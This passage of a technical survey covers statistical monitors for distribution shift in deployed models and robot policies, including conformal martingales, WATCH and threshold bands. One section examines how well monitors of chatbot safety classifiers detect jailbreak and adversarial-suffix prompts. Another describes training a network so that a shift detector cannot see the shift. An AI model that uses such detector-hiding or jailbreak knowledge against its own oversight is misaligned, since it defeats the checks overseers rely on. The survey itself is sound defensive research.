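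If $\hat U$ fails with probability at most $\delta_S$ and the confidence sequence with probability at most $\delta_T$, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. The test needs neither exchangeability nor a known distribution. With a suitable confidence sequence, the observations may drift as long as they are independent. But the loss must be bounded, so an engineer monitoring a distance estimate would have to cap its error at some number of metres.

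This method needs many labels. In the simulation above, 1,000 held-back data points put the upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the estimated risk. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the lower bound must exceed roughly 20 percent to trigger an alarm. If the true error rate has risen to 26 percent and each bound may fail with probability 2.5 percent, even an ideal bet typically needs nearly 400 labelled predictions to get the lower bound past that threshold.

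Labels may arrive late or in batches, and some predictions may never get one. The choice of which predictions to label should not depend on how the model performed, because an engineer who obtains labels mainly after accidents would overestimate the risk. For the braking car, the true distances are not available during driving, but an engineer could obtain them later from a lidar log. Frames from the same stop are not independent, so the engineer could summarise each stop by one loss, in which case 400 labels would require 400 stops.

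For drifting data, the test checks the average risk since deployment began, so a long period of low risk delays the alarm. Suppose the error rate is 13 percent for an hour and then jumps to 26 percent. Even with no statistical uncertainty, the average takes another 37.5 minutes to exceed 18 percent, the original rate plus the tolerance. Podkopaev and Ramdas point to Lorden's scheme of starting a new test at every observation, which removes this delay and bounds the average run length instead.

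Their image experiments show that how a change looks to a person is a poor guide to harm. They trained a small network on clean handwritten digits and then blurred the digits, moved them sideways or drew a zigzag across them. With a tolerance of 10 points, only the sideways shift was consistently harmful, although it is arguably the least disturbing to a person. They also tested a model that outputs sets of candidate labels on colour photographs with three levels of artificial fog. Only the thickest fog consistently reduced the model's coverage by more than 5 points.

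### Separate martingales for separate changes

Another approach keeps exchangeability as the null hypothesis and splits the evidence against it by the kind of change. Vovk (2020), in *Testing for concept shift online*, considers problems in which the label causes the observation, as a disease causes symptoms. In this example, a label shift changes how common each disease is, while a concept shift, in his sense, changes the symptoms of a given disease, as a new variant of a virus might.

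To detect concept shift alone, he ranks each new score only among earlier observations with the same label:

$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : y_i = y_n,\ s_i > s_n\} + \theta_n\,\#\{i \le n : y_i = y_n,\ s_i = s_n\}}{\#\{i \le n : y_i = y_n\}}$$

These p-values are independent and uniform if swapping observations with the same label doesn't change the joint distribution. The labels can follow any pattern. In a handwritten English letter, "q" nearly always comes before "u", but the shapes of the writer's "a"s may still be exchangeable.

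Another martingale detects label shift by giving every observation with the same label the same score. If the two martingales use independent random numbers to break ties, their product is a valid martingale for testing exchangeability. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the two logarithms, so the total evidence splits exactly between the two martingales.

On the postal digits, the concept-shift martingale ended near $10^{10}$ and grew mainly over the last 2,007 images. The label-shift martingale ended above the $4.7 \times 10^{18}$ of the earlier undivided martingale, so a change in which digits occur could explain the whole departure from exchangeability. Vovk chose the betting parameters partly because they worked well on these digits. He also used the same random seed for both martingales, which breaks the condition for multiplying them, though he expects the effect to be small.

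Splitting the evidence does not measure harm. The harmful streams of Podkopaev and Ramdas contain pure label shifts, so a label-conditional martingale would stay fair while the error rate doubled. But the split helps an engineer choose a repair. When class 1 rises from 25 to 75 percent of the points, moving the classifier's boundary to suit the new proportions brings the error rate back to 13 percent without retraining. A concept shift cannot be repaired this way, which is why Vovk regards it as the dangerous kind for a trained predictor.

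### Weights that absorb a mild change in the inputs

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm when adaptation fails. The paper uses "concept shift" for a change in the distribution of the label given the input, whereas Vovk uses it for a change in the distribution of the input given the label. In its example, a model predicts the risk of sepsis from a patient's age. If more young adults arrive, the model still works, because the training data cover them well. If a new microbe makes children much sicker, the relation between age and risk has changed.

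The key device is a weighted p-value, in which each reference score counts in proportion to a weight $w_i$ instead of equally:

$$p = \frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i > s} w_i + \theta \sum_{i:\,s_i = s} w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The sums include the new observation, whose score is $s$. When only the input distribution has changed, the right weight is the density ratio, the input's probability density under the new conditions divided by its density under the old ones.

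Suppose the reference set holds eight dry frames with errors below 0.6 m and two wet frames with errors of 0.9 and 1.2 m. A new wet frame has an error of 1.0 m. Without weighting, its p-value is at most 2/11, or 0.18. If wet frames have risen from 20 to 80 percent of the traffic, each wet frame gets weight 4 and each dry frame 0.25. The total weight is 14, and the 1.2 m frame and the new frame account for 8 of it. The p-value can therefore be as high as 8/14, or 0.57, because a 1.0 m error is ordinary for a wet frame.

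WATCH runs as follows:

1. The main martingale bets on unweighted p-values computed from the model's prediction errors. It needs the true labels.
2. A secondary martingale runs beside it and scores only the inputs, by their distance to the nearest earlier input.
3. When the secondary martingale passes a set level, adaptation begins. A classifier learns to tell old inputs from new ones, and its output gives an estimate of the density ratio.
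4. The main martingale continues with weighted p-values. The program stops adding observations to the reference set and keeps updating the weights.
5. The system calls for retraining if the main martingale reaches its threshold.

The null hypothesis is now that the relation between input and label is unchanged and that the estimated density ratio is accurate. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the secondary one has detected nothing, the likely cause is a change in the relation between input and label. If the secondary one has also detected a change, Prinster and colleagues diagnose a shift in the inputs too severe for the weights to correct. This rule would misdiagnose cases where the inputs and the relation change together.

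Diagnosing extreme inputs also depends on imperfect weights. A new frame far outside the reference data has a very large true density ratio, so with exact weights it would outweigh all the others. Its p-value would then almost equal the random number $\theta$ and provide no evidence. An alarm on such inputs must therefore start before adaptation begins, or come from weights that understate the change.

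The false-alarm guarantee also has a gap. Like the original proof, the proof that weighted p-values are independent works backwards through a growing reference set. It also assumes that the weights are correct. WATCH freezes the reference set when adaptation starts, which makes the p-values dependent again, as described earlier for fixed sets.

### How WATCH performed

Prinster and colleagues first tested WATCH on three tabular datasets, covering superconducting materials, bicycle hire and medical spending. After 500 test observations they changed the mix of inputs, but the change was harmless because the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90 percent of the time. The standard martingale raised needless alarms on all three datasets, while the weighted martingale raised none and its intervals became narrower.

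The choice of bet may account for some of the standard martingale's alarms. Coverage rose after the change, which suggests that the errors shrank and the p-values grew. The betting strategy also gains capital from large p-values, so the martingale can grow after an improvement. A power bet would tend to lose capital on such a change.

For changes in the relation between input and label, the comparison included the risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas with zero tolerance, which tracked how often the true value fell outside the prediction interval. The martingales and the plain risk test had a false-alarm probability of 1 percent, and the restarted versions had an average run length of 20,000. The table gives the average number of observations before the alarm.

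| Data | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Risk test | Weighted Shiryaev–Roberts | Risk test restarted at every observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superconductors | 176 | 174 | 985 | 150 | 224 |
| Bicycle hire | 183 | 183 | 685 | 145 | 163 |
| Medical spending | 121 | 121 | 514 | 104 | 107 |

Weighting barely slowed detection. The plain risk test took about four to six times as long as the martingale to detect a change, but restarting it removed most of that gap on two of the datasets. Restarting is slow to compute, however, because the work grows with the square of the number of observations. The martingale also used more information, since it ranked the size of each error, while the risk test recorded only whether the error exceeded a limit.

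On corrupted digits and photographs, the weighted martingale raised about a third as many needless alarms as the standard one. At the mildest corruption of the photographs, it was slightly slower and missed slightly more changes. At the strongest, it needed 130 observations on average to detect the change, compared with 170 for the standard martingale. These results depend on which changes count as harmful, which Prinster and colleagues decided by the strength of the corruption. The digit experiments of Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest that the strength of a shift does not always match the harm it does.

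### Monitoring safety classifiers

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studies four classifiers that score chatbot prompts for harmful content. Two of them, a fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, are small encoders with 86 million parameters. The other two, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, are language models with 8 and 9 billion parameters. Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five sources: paraphrased harmful prompts, prompts in Singlish, long multi-turn texts, jailbreaks from public databases, and harmful prompts with automatically optimised suffixes.

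The main monitor was a sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of the latest 100 or 200 scores with that of a reference window. In 86.8 percent of 800 runs, it raised an alarm after the change and no alarm on a matching unchanged stream. In the other runs, it raised an alarm before the change or on the unchanged stream. With the shorter window, it detected the change after about 40 prompts on average. Paraphrases took 28 to 35 prompts to detect with the small classifiers and 70 to 86 with the large ones.

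These alarms are weak evidence of a change in accuracy. The shifted prompts are mostly harmful, so the score distribution changes even when the classifier correctly gives them high scores. Leong therefore describes the result as detection of a constructed score change. Harmless traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing, raised the false-alarm rate of the window test with DeBERTa from 4.3 to 23.4 percent. Recalibrating on representative traffic lowered it to 2.6 percent.

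Leong's scan martingale starts a new martingale at every prompt and keeps the latest 50 running. Each uses the power betting function with $\kappa = 0.3$ on two-sided p-values computed from a fixed set of 500 harmless scores. An alarm is raised when any of them crosses a shared threshold. The false-alarm rate was at most 1 percent for every classifier without separate tuning, compared with 2 to 10 percent for the window test.

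Leong reports the martingale's rate as a measurement, "not as a proven anytime bound". The analysis does not prove that each bet is fair given the past when the reference set is fixed. Even if the bets were fair, adding up the error probabilities of 50 martingales would cover only 50 prompts, and the test streams were much longer. The streams were also redrawn from the same 500 reference scores, so they do not test how the monitor handles new harmless prompts.

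The scan martingale beat the window test in a narrow case, when paraphrased prompts gradually rose to 15 or 20 percent of the traffic that DeBERTa scored. At 20 percent, it detected the shift in 93 percent of streams, while the window test detected it in 67 to 87 percent, depending on how Leong set the threshold. On a synthetic version of the shifted scores, the window test detected 100 percent and the scan martingale 80 percent. With Llama Guard at 20 percent, the window test detected 97 percent and the scan martingale 13 percent. Leong has withdrawn the much larger lead reported in an earlier version of the paper and no longer claims any advantage in detection power.

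The size of the bet helps explain the weakness. With $\kappa = 0.3$, an ordinary prompt typically reduces the capital by about 40 percent, and a shifted one can multiply it by at most 14. If 15 percent of prompts are shifted, the capital shrinks in the long run even when each of them gets the lowest possible p-value. An alarm then requires several shifted prompts close together. With a milder bet, such as $\kappa = 0.5$, the capital could grow at that rate of shifted prompts.

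Leong also tried reweighting calibration data after an alarm, as WATCH does, using density ratios estimated from the classifiers' internal representations. For three of the four classifiers, the estimator separated old and new prompts so completely that every calibration prompt received the same minimum weight. Reducing the representations to 32 dimensions restored some adaptation for the two large models. A monitor that weights camera images could have the same problem.

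### Training the shift away

An engineer can also change the component so that a shift no longer affects it. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) trains a network on its task while penalising the growth of a conformal test martingale, which is computed on the network's internal features with the training data in the order of collection. He replaces the ranks with smooth approximations so that the martingale can be used in training. In a simulated robot task, he trained a policy on 300 demonstrations that came in three successive colour schemes of table and bowl. The policy kept working in a new, more extreme scheme, where an ordinarily trained policy degraded badly. The method also worked on two classification problems with a misleading cue, and on coloured digits it matched a method that must be told where in the training data the change occurred. It can fail if the training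 data do not vary in the respects that change later. For example, the robot's data varied in blue and green, so features that ignore those colours might still react to red. It can also fail if the detector is too weak to notice a shift, or if no useful features hide it. A monitor that uses only the trained features would be insensitive to the shifts that the training removed, so an engineer who wants to detect them would need to monitor the images as well.

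### What to do after an alarm

An alarm based only on inputs can come during the episode, but it does not show that the output is wrong. It therefore suits actions that have minor consequences and are easy to reverse. The braking car can slow down, switch from camera to radar, or hand control to a person, and if the shift proves harmless, the trip just takes longer. The fallback must not rely on the same camera.

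After an input alarm, the engineer can also label a random sample of the frames recorded since then and run the risk test on them. Leong similarly recommends treating alarms caused by harmless drift as triage signals rather than grounds for automatic enforcement.

Retraining needs stronger evidence, because it is expensive and can make a working model worse. An alarm from a risk test supports retraining directly, since it indicates that the error has risen by more than the engineer was willing to accept. The retraining schedules described earlier rely on error-based martingales, which give weaker support because they don't allow for an acceptable increase in error.

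The type of shift determines which data to use for retraining. If the inputs have moved outside the known range, the old labelled data are still correct, but the engineer needs to add examples from the new conditions. If the relation between input and label has changed, some of the old labels are now misleading, and the new model needs fresh ones. If only the proportions of the labels have changed, adjusting the decision boundary may be enough. After retraining, the monitor needs new reference scores, because the old ones measure the old model's errors.

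## Accumulated evidence compared with threshold bands

Most recent monitors for learned robots set a limit on a failure score and raise an alarm the first time the score crosses it, rather than accumulating evidence through bets. They monitor the robot's policy, a network that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, applies a threshold band to vision-language-action models, which are policies that also take a written instruction. It follows *SAFE* (2025), a detector for the same kind of model.

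### Calibrating a band on whole episodes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built FAIL-Detect, a failure detector for policies that imitate human demonstrations, which learns only from successful runs. Its most reliable score comes from a network that learns to turn observations from those runs into standard normal noise. The score is the squared distance of the network's output from zero, which tends to be large for unfamiliar observations.

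The band comes from a separate set of successful runs:

1. The engineer divides the runs into two groups.
2. The first group gives the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment $t$ and a scale $s_t$, which is larger at moments when successful runs differ more.
3. For each run in the second group, the engineer finds the largest excess over the average, $D = \max_t\,(\text{score}_t - \mu_t)/s_t$.
4. Of these $n$ values, $h$ is the $k$th smallest, where $k$ is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ rounded up.
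5. The limit at moment $t$ is $\mu_t + h\,s_t$.

A new successful run crosses the band at some point only if its $D$ exceeds $h$. If the new run is exchangeable with the second group, this happens with probability at most $\alpha$, by the earlier ranking argument for calibrating the capital on whole episodes. The formula in the appendix of Xu and colleagues subtracts the score from the average, which must be a slip, since an upper limit on scores requires subtracting the average from the score. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formula as above.

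Some monitors use simpler versions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) sets one constant limit for each task from the highest score in each calibration run. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this approach conservative, because a single limit has to exceed the scores at the noisiest moment of the task. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses a time-varying band but leaves out the $+1$ in step 4, and so treats its false-alarm level as approximate.

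### What FAIL-Detect achieved

Xu and colleagues tested four simulated tasks, such as putting a nut on a peg and passing a hammer between two arms, and two tasks on a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They set $\alpha$ to 5 percent throughout. To create unfamiliar conditions, they raised a simulated camera by 10 cm during a run, crumpled the real towel or changed its colour.

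The reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes left alone, was about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the robot. These figures are optimistic because they average the best of several scores in each setting, whereas an engineer would have to choose a score beforehand.

For one type of policy, the simulated bands used 523 to 693 successful runs per task to determine $h$. The real-robot bands used only 12 to 23. A 5 percent level needs at least 19 runs, and with 12 the lowest level the argument supports is 1/13, or 7.7 percent.

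Changing conditions caused the larger problem on the robot. When the band was calibrated on ordinary runs, most monitors did worse under the new conditions and sometimes flagged most runs, including successful ones. Xu and colleagues improved the results by calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions, but an engineer can do that only after learning that the conditions have changed.

### A flat limit against a bet

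The following calculation is illustrative and does not come from a published experiment. An episode has 300 frames with independent scores. Nominal scores are standard normal, and a change raises the mean. Each monitor may raise a false alarm in at most 5 percent of nominal episodes.

All nominal frames have the same distribution, so the band is flat. Its height $c$ satisfies $\Phi(c)^{300} = 0.95$, which gives $c \approx 3.58$. After the mean rises by one standard deviation, about one frame in 200 exceeds this height. If the change comes at the first frame, 23 percent of episodes end without an alarm, compared with 48 percent if it comes at frame 150.

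An ideal gambler knows the distributions before and after the change and bets with the ratio of their densities. After the change, the logarithm of her capital grows by 0.5 nats a frame on average. She needs a capital of 20, whose logarithm is 3.0, so if the change occurs at the first frame, she detects it in about 6 frames. The power bet with exponent 0.5 doesn't require knowing the size of the change and does nearly as well, gaining about 0.42 nats a frame and needing about 7 frames.

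If the change comes at frame 150, the ideal gambler has typically lost 75 nats and barely recovers them before the episode ends. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) analyses this loss and removes it by starting new bets at every frame. Suppose 300 gamblers join one by one, each with 1/300 of a unit. To reach the threshold alone, the one who joins at the change must multiply her money by 6,000, which takes about 17 frames. Gamblers who joined shortly before or after her also win, which shortens the wait to about 15 frames.

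The table extends the comparison to larger changes. It gives the average wait for the limit if the episode never ended, and the number of frames until the typical capital from the bets is large enough.

| Rise in the mean (standard deviations) | Flat limit | Ideal bet, change at frame 1 | Ideal bets, change at frame 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 6 | 15 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 1 | 2 |
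| 5 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |

For large changes, a practical bet can take longer to raise an alarm than the limit. With 1,000 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 1/1001, so the power bet with exponent 0.5 multiplies the capital by at most $0.5 \times \sqrt{1001} \approx 15.8$ per frame. This is below the alarm threshold of 20, so the bet needs two frames to detect a shift of five standard deviations, compared with a limit of about one. An exponent of 0.2 would give a factor of 50 and an alarm on the first frame, but a frame with a p-value of 1 would then reduce the capital by 80 percent.

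Longer episodes widen the gap in detection delay for small changes. With 3,000 frames, the limit rises to 4.14 standard deviations, and after a one-standard-deviation change about one frame in 1,200 crosses it. The gambler who starts betting at the change must now multiply her money by 60,000, which takes 22 frames instead of 17.

### What each method assumes

Assuming independent frames favours the martingale. Frames of real video are correlated, so the martingale would accumulate the same evidence repeatedly. Hennhöfer and colleagues state that, for the martingales in their software package, Ville's bound holds only if each betting factor is fair given the past.

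The threshold band assumes only that episodes are exchangeable, so the frames within an episode can depend on one another in any way. But the engineer has to fix a maximum episode length in advance, and false alarms add up over episodes. The martingale doesn't need a maximum length, but it assumes that the frames themselves are exchangeable.

A threshold band needs 99 successful calibration episodes for a 1 percent level, or almost 30,000 frames if each episode has 300. A martingale can start from 1,000 separate calibration frames, but a frame from the middle of a task gives little information about how the score behaves at the end.

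Neither assumption holds after a lasting change in what counts as normal. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes in operator behaviour, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why a guarantee from calibration data may not strictly hold in deployment. A band calibrated on a new robot could therefore raise too many false alarms on the same robot a year later.

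### Summing scores and calibrating the sum

An engineer can also accumulate evidence without a martingale, by summing the scores over time and using whole nominal episodes to set the limit on the sum. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) do this in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* with a monitor called STAC. It suits policies that plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap in time. STAC samples many versions of each plan and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed since the previous plan. A large change suggests that the robot is wavering between options.

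STAC adds up these distances from the start of the run. Agia and colleagues sum them to detect both policies that are slightly inconsistent throughout a run and policies that are inconsistent more often than usual. They set the limit at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful runs and prove that a new successful run crosses it with probability at most 5 percent. Because distances are never negative, the total at the end of a run is also its maximum.

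In a simulated task in which two robots close a box, STAC flagged 99 percent of failures and 6 percent of successes. On a real robot pushing a chair, it flagged 8 of 10 failures and 1 of 10 successes. The alarm threshold for the real robot was set using only 10 successful runs, which is too few to guarantee a false alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9 percent.

STAC cannot detect a policy that is consistently wrong, and when most failures were of this kind, it flagged 44 percent of them. Agia and colleagues therefore combined it with a vision-language model that judges from video whether the robot is making progress, and the two together flagged 93 percent. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents the same combination.

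The sum grows even when nothing is wrong, which can delay detection. Suppose the nominal scores in the 300-frame example average 2 instead of 0. Successful runs then total about 600, and the limit is about 628. If the mean rises by one standard deviation at frame 150, the total takes another 110 frames to reach the limit. Subtracting the nominal average from each score shortens the wait to about 33 frames. A CUSUM, which also resets to zero whenever its total would become negative, takes about 14 frames if it subtracts a further half a standard deviation from each score.

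Xu and colleagues measured how late STAC flags failures with its constant limit and with their time-varying band. The table gives times in control steps. Accuracy is a weighted average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged.

| Task and condition | Average time to complete | Alarm, constant limit | Alarm, band | Accuracy, constant limit | Accuracy, band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
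| Nut on peg, ordinary | 151 | 352 | 119 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Nut on peg, camera moved | 195 | 373 | 118 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Passing a hammer, ordinary | 469 | 655 | 313 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Passing a hammer, camera moved | 484 | 638 | 241 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Assembling a tool frame, ordinary | 480 | 662 | 295 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Assembling a tool frame, camera moved | 505 | 675 | 304 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Moving a can, ordinary | 116 | 384 | 306 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
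| Moving a can, camera moved | 116 | 386 | 208 | 0.26 | 0.05 |

With the constant limit, the alarm always came after a successful run would have ended. The band was faster in all eight settings and more accurate in five. It was less accurate in the two can tasks, where both versions did badly.

### A CUSUM calibrated on its peaks

*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (Rao, Zhao et al., 2026) replaces the plain sum with a CUSUM. The policies it studies produce actions by gradually transforming random noise, and the score measures how much the path from noise to action bends. The CUSUM subtracts the nominal average and a quarter of a standard deviation from each score before adding it. If the scores are normally distributed, this CUSUM is, up to a scale factor, the logarithm of the CUSUM of ideal bets on a rise of half a standard deviation in the mean.

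The limit is the 46th smallest of the CUSUM peaks from 50 successful runs, which gives a false-alarm level of 10 percent. The ranking argument is not exact because the same 50 runs also supply the average and standard deviation. The error seems small, since the median false-alarm rate on new successful runs was 9.7 percent. Across eight combinations of policy and benchmark, the bending score flagged 66 percent of failures on average. *SAFE* flagged 68 percent but needs failure examples for training.

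Rao and colleagues argue that time-varying bands fail late in long tasks. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failing robot often continues until a time limit. To calculate a band for late moments, engineers extend each finished run by repeating its last score. In one benchmark, the longest of 50 successful runs lasted about 38 blocks of actions, and the longest time limit was 52. After the longest successful run ends, the band is calculated entirely from repeated scores, although 53 percent of failing runs continued past that point.

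This objection concerns detection more than false alarms. A finished run can no longer cross the band, so repeating its last score can only raise the maximum that sets the limit. A much simpler monitor would raise an alarm whenever a run outlasts all 50 calibration runs. A new successful run does so with probability at most 1/51, so the false alarm rate would be at most 2 percent. By the same figures, this monitor would catch about half the failures in that benchmark, though late.

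The experiments do not test the argument against bands, because Rao and colleagues gave every score in their comparison the same CUSUM.

### Direct comparisons on robot policies

No published study appears to have run a conformal test martingale and a threshold band on the same robot episodes. The nearest comparison is in the supplement to *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a monitor for robots that do household tasks in simulation. One network predicts what the camera should see if the planned actions work, and the score measures how far that prediction is from what the camera actually sees. A second network can combine recent differences into one risk value.

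All versions had a target false alarm rate of 5 percent of successful episodes. The table shows the share of deliberate disturbances each version detected in time and how many control steps remained to act.

| Monitor | False alarms | Detected in time | Steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from one moment | 5.0% | 66.1% | 10.1 |
| Combined risk, constant limit | 7.1% | 71.5% | 11.4 |
| Combined risk, time-varying band | 4.8% | 77.9% | 13.2 |

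Combining evidence over time and letting the limit vary both helped, which suggests that an engineer can use them together. Accumulation accounts for only part of the gain of almost 12 points over the single-moment score, because the second network also trained on examples of failure and received a summary of earlier events in the episode. As Liu, Sun and colleagues point out, the guarantee covers only the first intervention in an episode, not what happens after the robot has changed its plan.

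One monitor for robot policies does feed conformal p-values into a CUSUM. Gupta (2026), in *How VLAs Fail Differently*, uses the rule

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mathbf{1}[p_t < \alpha] - \alpha\big)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[p_t < \alpha]$ is 1 for a small p-value and 0 otherwise. Gupta refers to formal false-alarm bounds but does not state them, and reports no detection rates or delays for this rule.

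The rule would need a high limit $h$ because its statistic has no downward drift on nominal data, where a p-value falls below $\alpha$ about a fraction $\alpha$ of the time. With independent p-values, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $h = 5$, the first false alarm comes after about 600 steps on average, and doubling $h$ raises this only to about 2,200. In a CUSUM made of fair bets, by contrast, doubling the logarithm of the threshold squares the guaranteed average run length.
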